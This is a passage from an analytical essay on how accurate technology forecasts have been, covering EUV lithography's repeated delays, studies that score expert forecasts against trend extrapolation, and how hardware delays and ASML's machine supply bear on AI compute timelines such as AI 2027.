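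Within that selection, Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias toward optimism or pessimism in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though they had less data to test these longer forecasts.

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from costs to use. It covers 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, whose use grew slowly, then rapidly, then levelled off. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead for technologies that had completed only 5 percent of their growth. But EUV had completed none of its growth when its developers made nearly all the forecasts scored here, and a set of mature technologies again leaves out technologies that failed.

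Published forecasts of a trend can also be consistently too cautious, the opposite of the error EUV's forecasters made. Wagenvoort and colleagues found that even the most aggressive official scenarios for solar power were too pessimistic. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) writes more generally that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels.

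### Scoring the experts

Predictions of named inventions have a worse record. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts predicting in their own fields did no better than other people.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each one, and by their average ratings about 45 percent had happened by 2000. The share was about 80 percent in computing and communications, far higher than in other fields.

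Part of that gap may reflect what Kahn and Wiener predicted in each field. "Pervasive business use of computers" extends the use of a machine that already existed, whereas human hibernation, among the worst-rated items, needs an invention. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They also gave odds as high as five to one, or 83 percent, for a separate list of "less likely" innovations, which implies even more confidence in the main 100.

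In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that technology forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which seems to contradict the record of EUV. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

In a later study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the same research group examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by no more than 30 percent of the predicted wait, so an event forecast ten years ahead could come up to three years early or late. By that rule, 35 percent of forecasts succeeded overall, and 37 percent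 of those about technology. A random guess would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. Extrapolations of quantitative trends did best, at 48 percent, and expert opinion did worst among the methods with a reasonable sample, at 16 percent.

None of the 14 EUV production forecasts has a wait ratio within the limit of 1.3. The two best, from the 2007 and 2015 roadmaps, have ratios of 1.33.

Mullins also found that early and late errors were equally common, but the timing figures cover only events that eventually happened, which excludes 187 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Mullins had already removed 12 other forecasts that missed by more than 23 years.

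The omission matters most for the expert forecasts, nearly all of which come from a 1964 survey by the research organisation RAND. Of the 58 in the analysis, 19 came true, on average six years before the predicted date, which makes the experts look pessimistic. But the other 39 had not come true by the time of the study, decades after the survey. If these count as too early, at least two thirds of the 58 were too early. The six-year average is also doubtful, because some of the inventions predicted in 1964 seem to have existed by then. One was a light, rocket-type weapon for soldiers, a description that fits the bazooka of 1942.

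*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concluded that it is hard to learn much from long-range forecasting exercises, because many forecasts are too vague to score and the facts needed to score them can be hard to find. The EUV forecasts mostly avoid these problems because they name a machine and a year.

### Overruns in large projects

EUV was also a large engineering project. The best-known data on such projects come from the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. In 2002, he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published a study of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the overrun averaged 28 percent overall, about 45 percent for railways and 20 percent for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest error could not explain this and that promoters understated costs to get projects approved.

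The errors were in the same direction as EUV's, and one of the explanations also fits, since EUV's developers had to keep their funding too. But these are cost overruns, and builders of roads and railways use proven methods. Nuclear power is probably a closer comparison because its builders were still developing the technology. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

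### An invention and a trend

The table brings together the evidence on the two kinds of forecast.

| Forecasts | Kind | Accuracy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV production | Invention | Median wait ratio of 2.1 | All too early |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Mostly inventions | 45 percent happened by 2000 | Majority too early |
| RAND's expert survey | Mostly inventions | 17 percent within 30 percent of the wait | At least two thirds too early |
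| Transistor cost, ten years ahead | Trend | Typical error of 2.3 years | No clear bias in the pooled data |
| Half-pitch in the roadmaps | Trend | Rarely more than two years off | Accurate or too late |

People who forecast inventions usually predicted them too early, while those who extrapolated trends made smaller errors in both directions. A plausible reason is that an invention needs all its parts, but a trend can continue by any of several routes. If three independent pieces of work each have a 50 percent chance of being finished on time, a machine that needs all three has a 13 percent chance of being on time (0.5³), and a trend that needs at least one has an 88 percent chance of continuing (1 − 0.5³).

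But the comparison is biased in favor of trends, because the lists of inventions include failures and the databases of trends mostly do not. A fair test would score both kinds of forecast for the same technologies, which none of these studies did. The roadmaps come closest. Their forecasts were much more accurate for the half-pitch than for the machines that would print it, but they also missed the end of one trend, the growth of clock frequency.

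### Choosing a reference class

Anyone correcting a new forecast has to decide which of these records applies. Forecasters use "the outside view" to mean reasoning from past cases, and "the inside view" to mean reasoning from how the thing being forecast works.

Luke Muehlhauser thinks the outside view works best when past cases have a similar causal structure to the new one, and the inside view works best when forecasters understand the causes well and have few similar cases. He gives processor speed as an example where the inside view should work better. Anyone who extrapolated its long growth would have missed the break in 2004, but the roadmap's experts missed it too, even though they understood the physics behind it.

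The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for familiar kinds of problem. For new ones, he objects that each side in a dispute picks the reference class that supports its own conclusion, and nothing settles which class is right. This is nicknamed "reference class tennis". For example, a pessimist about a new machine can group it with EUV, X-ray and 157 nm lithography, while an optimist can group it with immersion lithography. Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and draw only loose, qualitative conclusions. He adds that people who rely on a single class often give more precise answers than their knowledge allows.

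The economist Robin Hanson defends the outside view for these difficult cases. Plausible mechanisms are easy to invent, but forecasters can test them only where they have plenty of data. He argues that forecasters should therefore approach unfamiliar questions with ideas that have already worked on familiar ones.

To resolve the dispute, Muehlhauser suggests using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything specific the forecaster knows. Suppose a supplier promises a new machine in four years. It might arrive on time, as immersion did, take eight years, as EUV's record suggests, or never arrive, like X-ray lithography. An optimist gives these outcomes 60, 25 and 15 percent, and a pessimist gives them 35, 45 and 20 percent. The optimist's median is four years and the pessimist's is eight. They still disagree about how to weight the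 classes, but both now see at least a 40 percent chance of a long delay or a cancellation, a risk they would miss if they relied only on the supplier's date.

Combining classes helps less when their forecasts err in the same direction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's and Wright's laws and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging the two would remove little of the error. New lithography methods have the same problem, since most depended on the same few suppliers and lost out to the same improvements in DUV.

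Hanson's argument is strong for cost trends, where Farmer and Lafond tested a simple method on thousands of past forecasts. It gives less support to a rule such as "double the wait", which comes from one machine. Yudkowsky's complaint about false precision applies to that rule, because a single case can suggest a typical error but not how much errors vary between cases.

### When EUV is a fair comparison

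If the relevant reference class depends on causal structure, EUV should carry more weight for forecasts that share the features that delayed it. The table compares these forecasts with cases that lack those features.

| Feature | EUV | A case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Large performance gap | In 2011 customers needed about 25 times the source power they had | In early 2016 the laboratory source needed 1.25 times its power |
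| Unproven physics | Engineers did not yet know how to get enough light from a tin droplet | Immersion relied on optics that microscope makers had long used |
| New supporting products | Masks, resists and inspection tools all had to change | Immersion kept existing masks and resists |
| No other route to the same result | Only an EUV machine could meet a forecast for EUV | Chipmakers could reach a half-pitch with multiple patterning |
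| One supplier | Only ASML was left after 2011 | Several companies sold DUV machines |

The performance gap is the easiest to measure in advance, and suppliers' power forecasts became far more accurate as it closed. The need for new masks and resists has the broadest support, because in Adner and Kapoor's study it separated the fast generations of machines from the slow or failed ones.

The argument for counting suppliers when forecasting delays is weaker than it looks. Forecasters made some of their worst errors in 2001, when EUV still had several developers, so having a single supplier may be as much a result of the technology's difficulty as a cause of delay. A sole supplier still matters to a forecaster, because no rival can deliver if that supplier fails.

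A forecaster can learn little about delay from EUV's other prominent features. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University that published VerWey's study, stresses the decades of research, the public-private partnerships and the patient capital behind EUV. X-ray lithography also had long research and patient capital, but never reached production. These features may help explain how EUV survived, but they aren't enough to tell a late technology from a cancelled one.

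The list is also incomplete, since the 450 mm wafer failed even though it depended less than EUV did on a single supplier and on unproven physics. It is easy to find features that fit a case once its outcome is known. Mullins looked for combinations of attributes, such as method, subject and time frame, that would predict a forecast's accuracy, and found none. Those attributes were much cruder than the features in the table, but nobody has tested the table's features on a large sample.

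A forecast that shares most of these features should include a longer expected wait and a real chance of cancellation. One that shares few of them, such as a forecast of the cost of computing from all sources, is more like the trends Farmer and Lafond studied, so their formula is better than EUV's wait ratio for estimating its error. Many forecasts have elements of both kinds, because a trend may come to depend on one machine once engineers have used up the alternatives, as chipmakers nearly had by 2019.

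## Where hardware delays enter forecasts of AI compute

Forecasts of AI compute mostly project a trend, but that trend depends partly on chips that only certain machines can make. If one of those machines is delayed, the effect on an AI timeline depends on which factors of training compute the delay affects and how fast the other factors are growing.

### Two ways to split training compute

One way follows the money:

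training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × effective training time.

The effective training time is the length of the run multiplied by the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of chips that each cost $25,000 and can perform 10^15 operations a second. Together they can perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. Running them for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed gives about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

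The other way follows the silicon:

training compute = performance per chip area × chip area produced × share used × effective training time.

The share used is the fraction of the world's AI chips that one developer devotes to the run.

In the first formula, a late manufacturing technology affects only price-performance, because each dollar buys fewer transistors without finer patterns. In the second, it slows growth in performance per area and may also reduce the area factories produce, either because multiple patterning takes more machine time per wafer or because factories can't get enough of the new machines.

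The two formulas describe the same quantity, so they have to agree. If factories can't produce more chip area, a developer that doubles its spending can still get more chips, but only by outbidding someone else. If all developers double their spending, chip prices rise and price-performance falls. Extra spending can therefore make up for slow progress in transistors, but not for long if the supply of chips is fixed.

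### What a one-year stall costs

Suppose training compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year. Price-performance contributes a factor of 1.4, and everything else, mainly spending, contributes 2.54. Price-performance then stands still for a year before resuming its old pace. The developer ends that year with 2.54 times its original compute instead of 3.55 times, and remains a factor of 1.4 behind the old path. Making up that factor takes

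ln 1.4 / ln 3.55 ≈ 0.27 years,

so the developer reaches every later level of compute about three months late. If spending has stopped growing, price-performance is the only source of growth, and the same stall costs ln 1.4 / ln 1.4 = 1 year.

The rate for price-performance is about right. Recent studies of AI hardware found doubling times of 2.46, 2.0 and 1.7 years, or annual growth factors of 1.33, 1.41 and 1.50. The total is harder to check. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that the leading AI company's stock of chips would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year until the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry.

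The largest single training run may not have grown at all that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They stressed that they were extremely uncertain. If they were right, developers used their many additional chips for other things, such as experiments and serving customers. The stall calculation therefore applies better to a developer's total compute than to its largest run.

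Developers also get more from each operation as their methods improve. Forecasters multiply compute by this gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the gain by training small models with the public methods and datasets of different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

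The table applies the formula to several growth rates, with and without this software progress. The fourth row uses Dean's expectation that a wafer shortage will slow annual growth in chip production from a factor of 1.65 to 1.25 after 2027, while performance per area keeps improving by a factor of 1.35 a year.

| Case | Total growth a year | Hardware's part | Delay from a one-year stall | Delay with software progress |
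|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3.55 | 1.4 | 3.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Leading company to 2027 (Dean) | 3.4 | 1.35 | 2.9 months | 1.9 months |
| World stock in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.4 months | 2.8 months |
| Chip production after 2027 (Dean) | 1.69 | 1.35 | 6.9 months | 3.1 months |
| Flat spending | 1.4 | 1.4 | 12 months | 4.2 months |

The fourth row leaves out growth in a company's share of the world's chips, because that growth is limited. Dean expected the leading company's share to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year and reach about 20 percent by the end of 2027. At that pace, the company would own every AI chip in the world four years later.

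A lasting slowdown delays compute growth more than a temporary stall does. If the annual improvement in price-performance falls permanently from a factor of 1.4 to 1.2, a developer with growing budgets needs 6.2 years instead of 5.5 to increase its compute a thousandfold. A developer with flat spending needs 38 years instead of 21.

We can apply the formula to the EUV delay. Forecasts of EUV production missed by more than six years on average, but chipmakers lost much less than six years of progress. The loss in density was probably between 15 to 20 percent, the gap between TSMC's two 7 nm processes, and a factor of 1.8, the gap between its first 7 nm process and its 5 nm process. If price-performance fell by the same factors, a delay like EUV's would set a developer back two to six months at 3.55-fold growth, and six to 21 months with flat spending. The smaller figures depend on chipmakers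 having a substitute as good as multiple patterning was.

### The projections of 2020 to 2022

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the biological anchors method, which draws comparisons with the human brain, to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, and then asked when a developer could afford it. Cotra assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years, and acknowledged that someone who knew more about hardware could easily improve on this assumption. Doubling every 2.5 years gives a factor of 5.3 over the six years to 2026. Doubling every two years, which fits NVIDIA's data-centre processors with 16-bit numbers, gives a factor of 8. On that measure hardware is about a year and a half ahead of Cotra's assumption, while on Epoch AI's older 2.46-year trend it would be almost exactly on schedule.

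Cotra also expected the gains to level off eventually. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* reports Cotra's limit as about six orders of magnitude above 2020 price-performance. This figure allowed for smaller transistors, more specialised chips and cheaper production. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings, or 50 years at Cotra's rate, so it is too early to test the limit.

Epoch AI's own 2022 projection put a limit much closer. In data on 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the improvement in speed. The model extrapolated both to their limits. Transistors would stop shrinking at around 0.7 to 3 nm, with a median date of 2030. Designers could still add cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each. After that, the projected speed is flat at between 10^14 and 10^15 operations a second with 32-bit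 numbers. Allowing for uncertainty in both limits, the plateau would begin between 2027 and 2035.

The forecast's starting date has not arrived, but two of its assumptions already look doubtful. Epoch AI used the number in a manufacturing process's name to measure transistor size, because it found that this number and the transistor's smallest dimension had shrunk at a similar rate. But process names no longer match any length on the chip. A company can keep lowering the number after the lengths have stopped shrinking, or stop lowering it for reasons unrelated to physical limits. The predicted date of the first limit therefore depends partly on how companies name their processes for marketing.

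The model also left out tensor cores, which do most of the work in AI training. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and it came out in the year of the forecast. Anyone who read the projected range as a ceiling on AI hardware would have been wrong immediately, although the forecast for 32-bit numbers may yet prove right. (Epoch AI converts its range into 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar over three years. But a processor running at 10^14 operations a second for three years performs about 10^22 operations in total, so the reader still has to divide by its price.)

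Epoch AI compares its own estimates with others, including one from 2021 by a writer called Veedrac, who argued that transistor density could still improve by a factor of 20 to 100, depending on whether chipmakers learned to stack layers of transistors. The factor of 20 is based on the industry roadmap, the IRDS, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by around 2028, compared with about 50 million in NVIDIA's processors when Veedrac was writing.

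Progress since then has been much slower. The H100 had 98 million transistors per square millimetre in 2022. Dean expected NVIDIA's next move, from TSMC's N4 process to N3, to contribute a factor of 1.7 to performance. If density rises by as much, the chips of early 2027 will have about 170 million, a sixth of the roadmap's figure, with a year or two left to reach it. The comparison is a little unfair because a whole processor is always less dense than its logic circuits, but that can't account for a factor of six. The roadmaps of the 1990s and 2001 were far more accurate about density.

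### AI 2027 and its successors

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. For its compute supplement, Dean measured the world's stock of AI chips in H100 equivalents. The stock would grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, about 2.25-fold a year. This growth rate is the product of two yearly factors, 1.35 for performance per unit of chip area and 1.65 for the chip area produced.

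The factor of 1.35 extrapolates a historical trend, which Dean checked against NVIDIA's plans. The next widely used processor, Rubin, would be about six times as fast as the H100 but use 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per area would rise by a factor of 2.5 in three years, or 1.36 a year. The factor of 1.65 comes from two later steps in making an AI chip, packaging the processor with its memory and producing the stacked memory. Dean expected the capacity for each to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because the products were becoming harder to make.

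Lithography did not limit the number of AI chips through 2027 in this forecast. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's capacity on its two most advanced processes, and Dean calculated that they would need no more than about 40 percent by 2027. AI companies could take wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones. Wafers run short only after 2027, and from then on a shortage of lithography machines would reduce the number of AI chips.

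Early results are above the forecast. Dean forecast that the stock of AI compute would grow from 8.5 million to 18 million H100-equivalents during 2025, a factor of 2.1, and that annual production would grow by a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew by a factor of 3 and production by 2.7. If both started from the same stock, the actual stock was about five months ahead of Dean's schedule by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, rated compute growth lower, as mostly on pace. Across all their quantitative predictions, they estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. AI 2027 was therefore too optimistic about 2025 even though compute growth was on or ahead of schedule.

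The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since built a model in which growth in compute and in the number of human researchers slows in later years. Lifland and Kokotajlo used it in February 2026 to estimate how much such slowdowns would delay AI progress. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. With slower growth in both training compute and staff, it would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of between half a year and a year.

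The group's later revisions were larger and had little to do with chips. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. All the reasons the update gave concerned the length and difficulty of the programming tasks that AI systems could do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then introduced a new way to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder would need, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on the revenue of AI companies, but the group's dates hardly moved.

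The forecasts changed again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the odds of its arriving before 2029 at even. The main reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent.

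Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, made an opposing forecast in 2025. He argued that growth in training compute would slow sharply after about 2028, because companies could not keep multiplying their spending unless AI became a transformative commercial success. At the rates used above, compute grows 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028, a total factor of 3.55^6 ≈ 2,000. If spending then stayed flat and compute grew 1.4-fold a year, the next factor of 2,000 would take 23 years, until about 2051.

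It is too early to judge the forecast slowdown, but the condition it depends on has not begun to hold. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the AI 2027 scenario. According to Epoch AI, the company's internal forecast is that its data centres will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

| Forecast | Hardware assumption | Basis | Outcome by late 2026 |
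|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | Past trend | On schedule or above |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Processor speed levels off between 2027 and 2035 | Limits on transistor size and cores | Not yet due; already passed with 16-bit numbers |
| Veedrac, 2021 | 20 times the density by about 2028 | IRDS roadmap | Well below |
| Dean, 2025 | Stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year | Past trend and suppliers' plans | Above |
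| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Growth slows in later years | Limits on compute and staff | Not yet due; no slowdown in 2025 |
| Nesov, 2025 | Growth slows sharply after 2028 | Limits on spending | Not yet due |

Transistors improved more slowly than expected, and the forecast that relied on the industry's roadmap for them overestimated progress the most. Total compute from AI chips still grew faster than forecast, because companies used better designs and far more silicon.

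### Progress without much more compute

If most progress in AI came from adding chips, an error in forecasting chips would carry over almost fully into a forecast of AI progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives one way to test whether most progress does come from chips, with new data on the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this loss central to understanding progress in AI.

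In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) used these data to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. They fitted two straight lines and left out an internal OpenAI model, so the second line is based on less than a year of releases.

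Ordinary growth in compute can't explain such a bend. Under the usual scaling law,

loss = floor + A × compute^(−α),

where A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor, so the yearly falls shrink as that remainder shrinks. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast through compute alone, the logarithm of compute would have to grow at least 7.1 times as fast too. A company that had been multiplying its pretraining compute by 3.55 a year would have to start multiplying it by 3.55^7.1, or about 8,000.

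But OpenAI may have been increasing its pretraining compute by far less than a factor of 3.55 a year. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, calls it common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used chips it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. gw thinks METR should have included this as the default explanation.

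If pretraining compute had been growing by a factor of only 1.3 a year, a sevenfold steepening would require growth of 1.3^7.1 ≈ 6.4 times a year. A company with spare chips could briefly sustain that rate, even without better software. Hardware would then account for more of the acceleration than it appears to in METR's graph, and the acceleration would end once the spare chips were in use. These rates are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for each model.

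In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and in 2024 changed how its models divide text into units. He also quotes a METR staff member who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

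As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss also misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

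Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so progress from it depends partly on hardware. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability at about the time reasoning models appeared. In the same months, developers increased their use of reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer. The fourth measure, a set of programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

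A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had predicted that such a speed-up would be temporary. The commenter argued that once developers spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, they could no longer increase reinforcement learning compute faster than total compute, and that the speed-up would have brought the trend forward by less than a year. The faster progress that METR saw in late 2026 is evidence against an early end to the speed-up, but it doesn't refute the argument, because METR attributes most of the recent speed-up to a different cause, AI's help with research.

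### Would developers absorb a delay?

Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, took the events of 2026 as evidence against the strongest claims about hardware bottlenecks. If progress depended tightly on both researchers and chips, extra research labour would achieve little without more chips to run experiments. But in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) observes that progress had roughly doubled in speed while compute grew no faster than before. He concludes that compute was not yet a tight bottleneck but could become one later, which he says was always the more plausible version of the claim.

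In simple models, too, most of the uncertainty comes from factors other than hardware. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that its date depends most on how quickly returns to software research diminish and how slowly automation spreads through research tasks. The other inputs have modest effects. But the 2032 date assumes that compute keeps growing at its current rate, so we can't use the model to judge how well AI progress would hold up during a long interruption to that growth.

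From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) attributes this growth to compute and algorithms, and treats algorithmic progress as a product of the compute researchers have for experiments. Slower compute growth would therefore slow AI progress both directly and through algorithms. In the simplest case, where algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, halving that growth would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to 14.

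This undermines the last column of the stall table. With flat spending, software progress cut the delay caused by a one-year stall from 12 months to about four, but only if software kept improving at its old pace. If software research stops whenever compute stops growing, the delay returns to 12 months. The paper excludes from the start the possibility that AI will improve its own software fast enough to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and the AI Futures Project think this may happen, so the two sides differ less about chips than about whether software can advance without more of them.

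Some evidence suggests that software progress depends on hardware. Patel and Han think better model designs mainly let developers use much more compute without training breaking down, rather than saving compute. Such designs are of little use to a developer whose stock of chips has stopped growing. Other methods help only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A forecaster who credited the whole factor of 4 to software would expect too much from software alone. Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time. Companies have not published the measurements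 that would show whether the error is small.

The argument that the industry can absorb a hardware delay is strongest while budgets are growing. During EUV's delay, chipmakers used multiple patterning, designers added tensor cores, and AI companies bought more chips. Judging by Dean's numbers, AI companies can also take a larger share of existing factories' output until about 2027. All of these have limits. Tensor cores were a single large improvement, a company can't buy more than all the chips, and no one can multiply spending by 2.5 every year for long. Once these limits are reached, most growth in compute has to come from better chips and more wafers, which are the two parts of the forecast that a late lithography machine affects.

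Forecasters disagree about how much hardware delays matter partly because they disagree about when AI will replace human researchers. Chipmakers choose a manufacturing process about two years before production, so machines that ASML has yet to deliver can have almost no effect on chips made in 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will replace human researchers that year, a lithography machine's delay from 2029 to 2032 will not affect when it happens. For a forecaster who expects it in the late 2030s, after budgets have levelled off, a three-year delay in better chips could postpone it by most of three years, and the number of machines ASML can build becomes one of the main inputs to the forecast.

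## Forecasts still open: machine supply, High-NA EUV and China's programme

Until 2019, people argued about when EUV would work. Now that it does, anyone forecasting AI compute has to estimate how many machines ASML, the only supplier, can build. It is still uncertain when two newer efforts will be ready. High-NA EUV, the second generation of the machine, has only just entered production, and China is trying to build its own EUV machine.

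### How many machines

In November 2022 ASML (2022) told investors it planned to have capacity for 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, and 20 High-NA machines a year by 2027 or 2028. In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard (0.33 aperture) EUV machines at about 65 for the year. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027 and was studying another 30 percent for 2028. Together, these increases would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML would pass 90 at least two years later than it had planned.

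Total sales were even further below the planned capacity of 690 machines. ASML's financial tables, which count all lithography machines together, show 380 new ones sold in 2024 and 300 in 2025. Yet revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, within the range of €30 to €40 billion that ASML had given in 2022. The company was selling fewer but more expensive machines. ASML reports that sales of EUV and immersion machines rose in 2025, while it sold fewer of the simpler DUV models.

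Faster machines also made up for most of the shortfall in numbers. ASML said on an investor call (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*) that most of the standard EUV machines it sold in 2025 were a new model that prints 220 wafers an hour, up from 160. A year's output of 65 such machines can expose 14,300 wafers an hour, almost as many as 90 of the older ones (14,400). This comparison overstates the recovery a little, because a 2023 ASML roadmap already listed the 220-wafer model, so the people who planned for 90 machines probably expected them to be faster too.

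### Too few machines or too little demand foreseen?

ASML's forecasts of its own sales suggest that it misjudged demand. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below those of 2025. In January 2026, ASML (2026) forecast €34 to €39 billion. ASML (2026) raised the lower end to €36 billion in April, then raised the range to €43 to €45 billion in July and €44 to €45 billion in October. The midpoint of the October range is 22 percent above January's and exceeds €44 billion, the low end of ASML's 2022 projection for 2030.

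ASML could raise its output this quickly because it had prepared to do so. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the company could meet only about half of demand during the Covid boom and responded with an expansion that it could activate when needed. StatementDog's summary of the July 2026 investor call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), reports that the increases planned for 2027 and 2028 need no new clean rooms. ASML probably built 65 machines instead of 90 because it had too few orders when it had to decide how many to build. Its new bookings rose from €5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €13.2 billion in the fourth.

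In April 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". By July customers had booked nearly all the expanded EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. In October Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) adds that ASML was looking for more than the 30 percent it had been studying for 2028, and that some customers wanted to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030.

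This error is the opposite of the one in the old EUV dates, when ASML and its customers expected too much too soon. If a machine maker underestimates demand, its customers will face a shortage a year or two later, because the maker has to order parts long before it can deliver. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. ASML can't grow by 30 percent unless each of its important suppliers can too.

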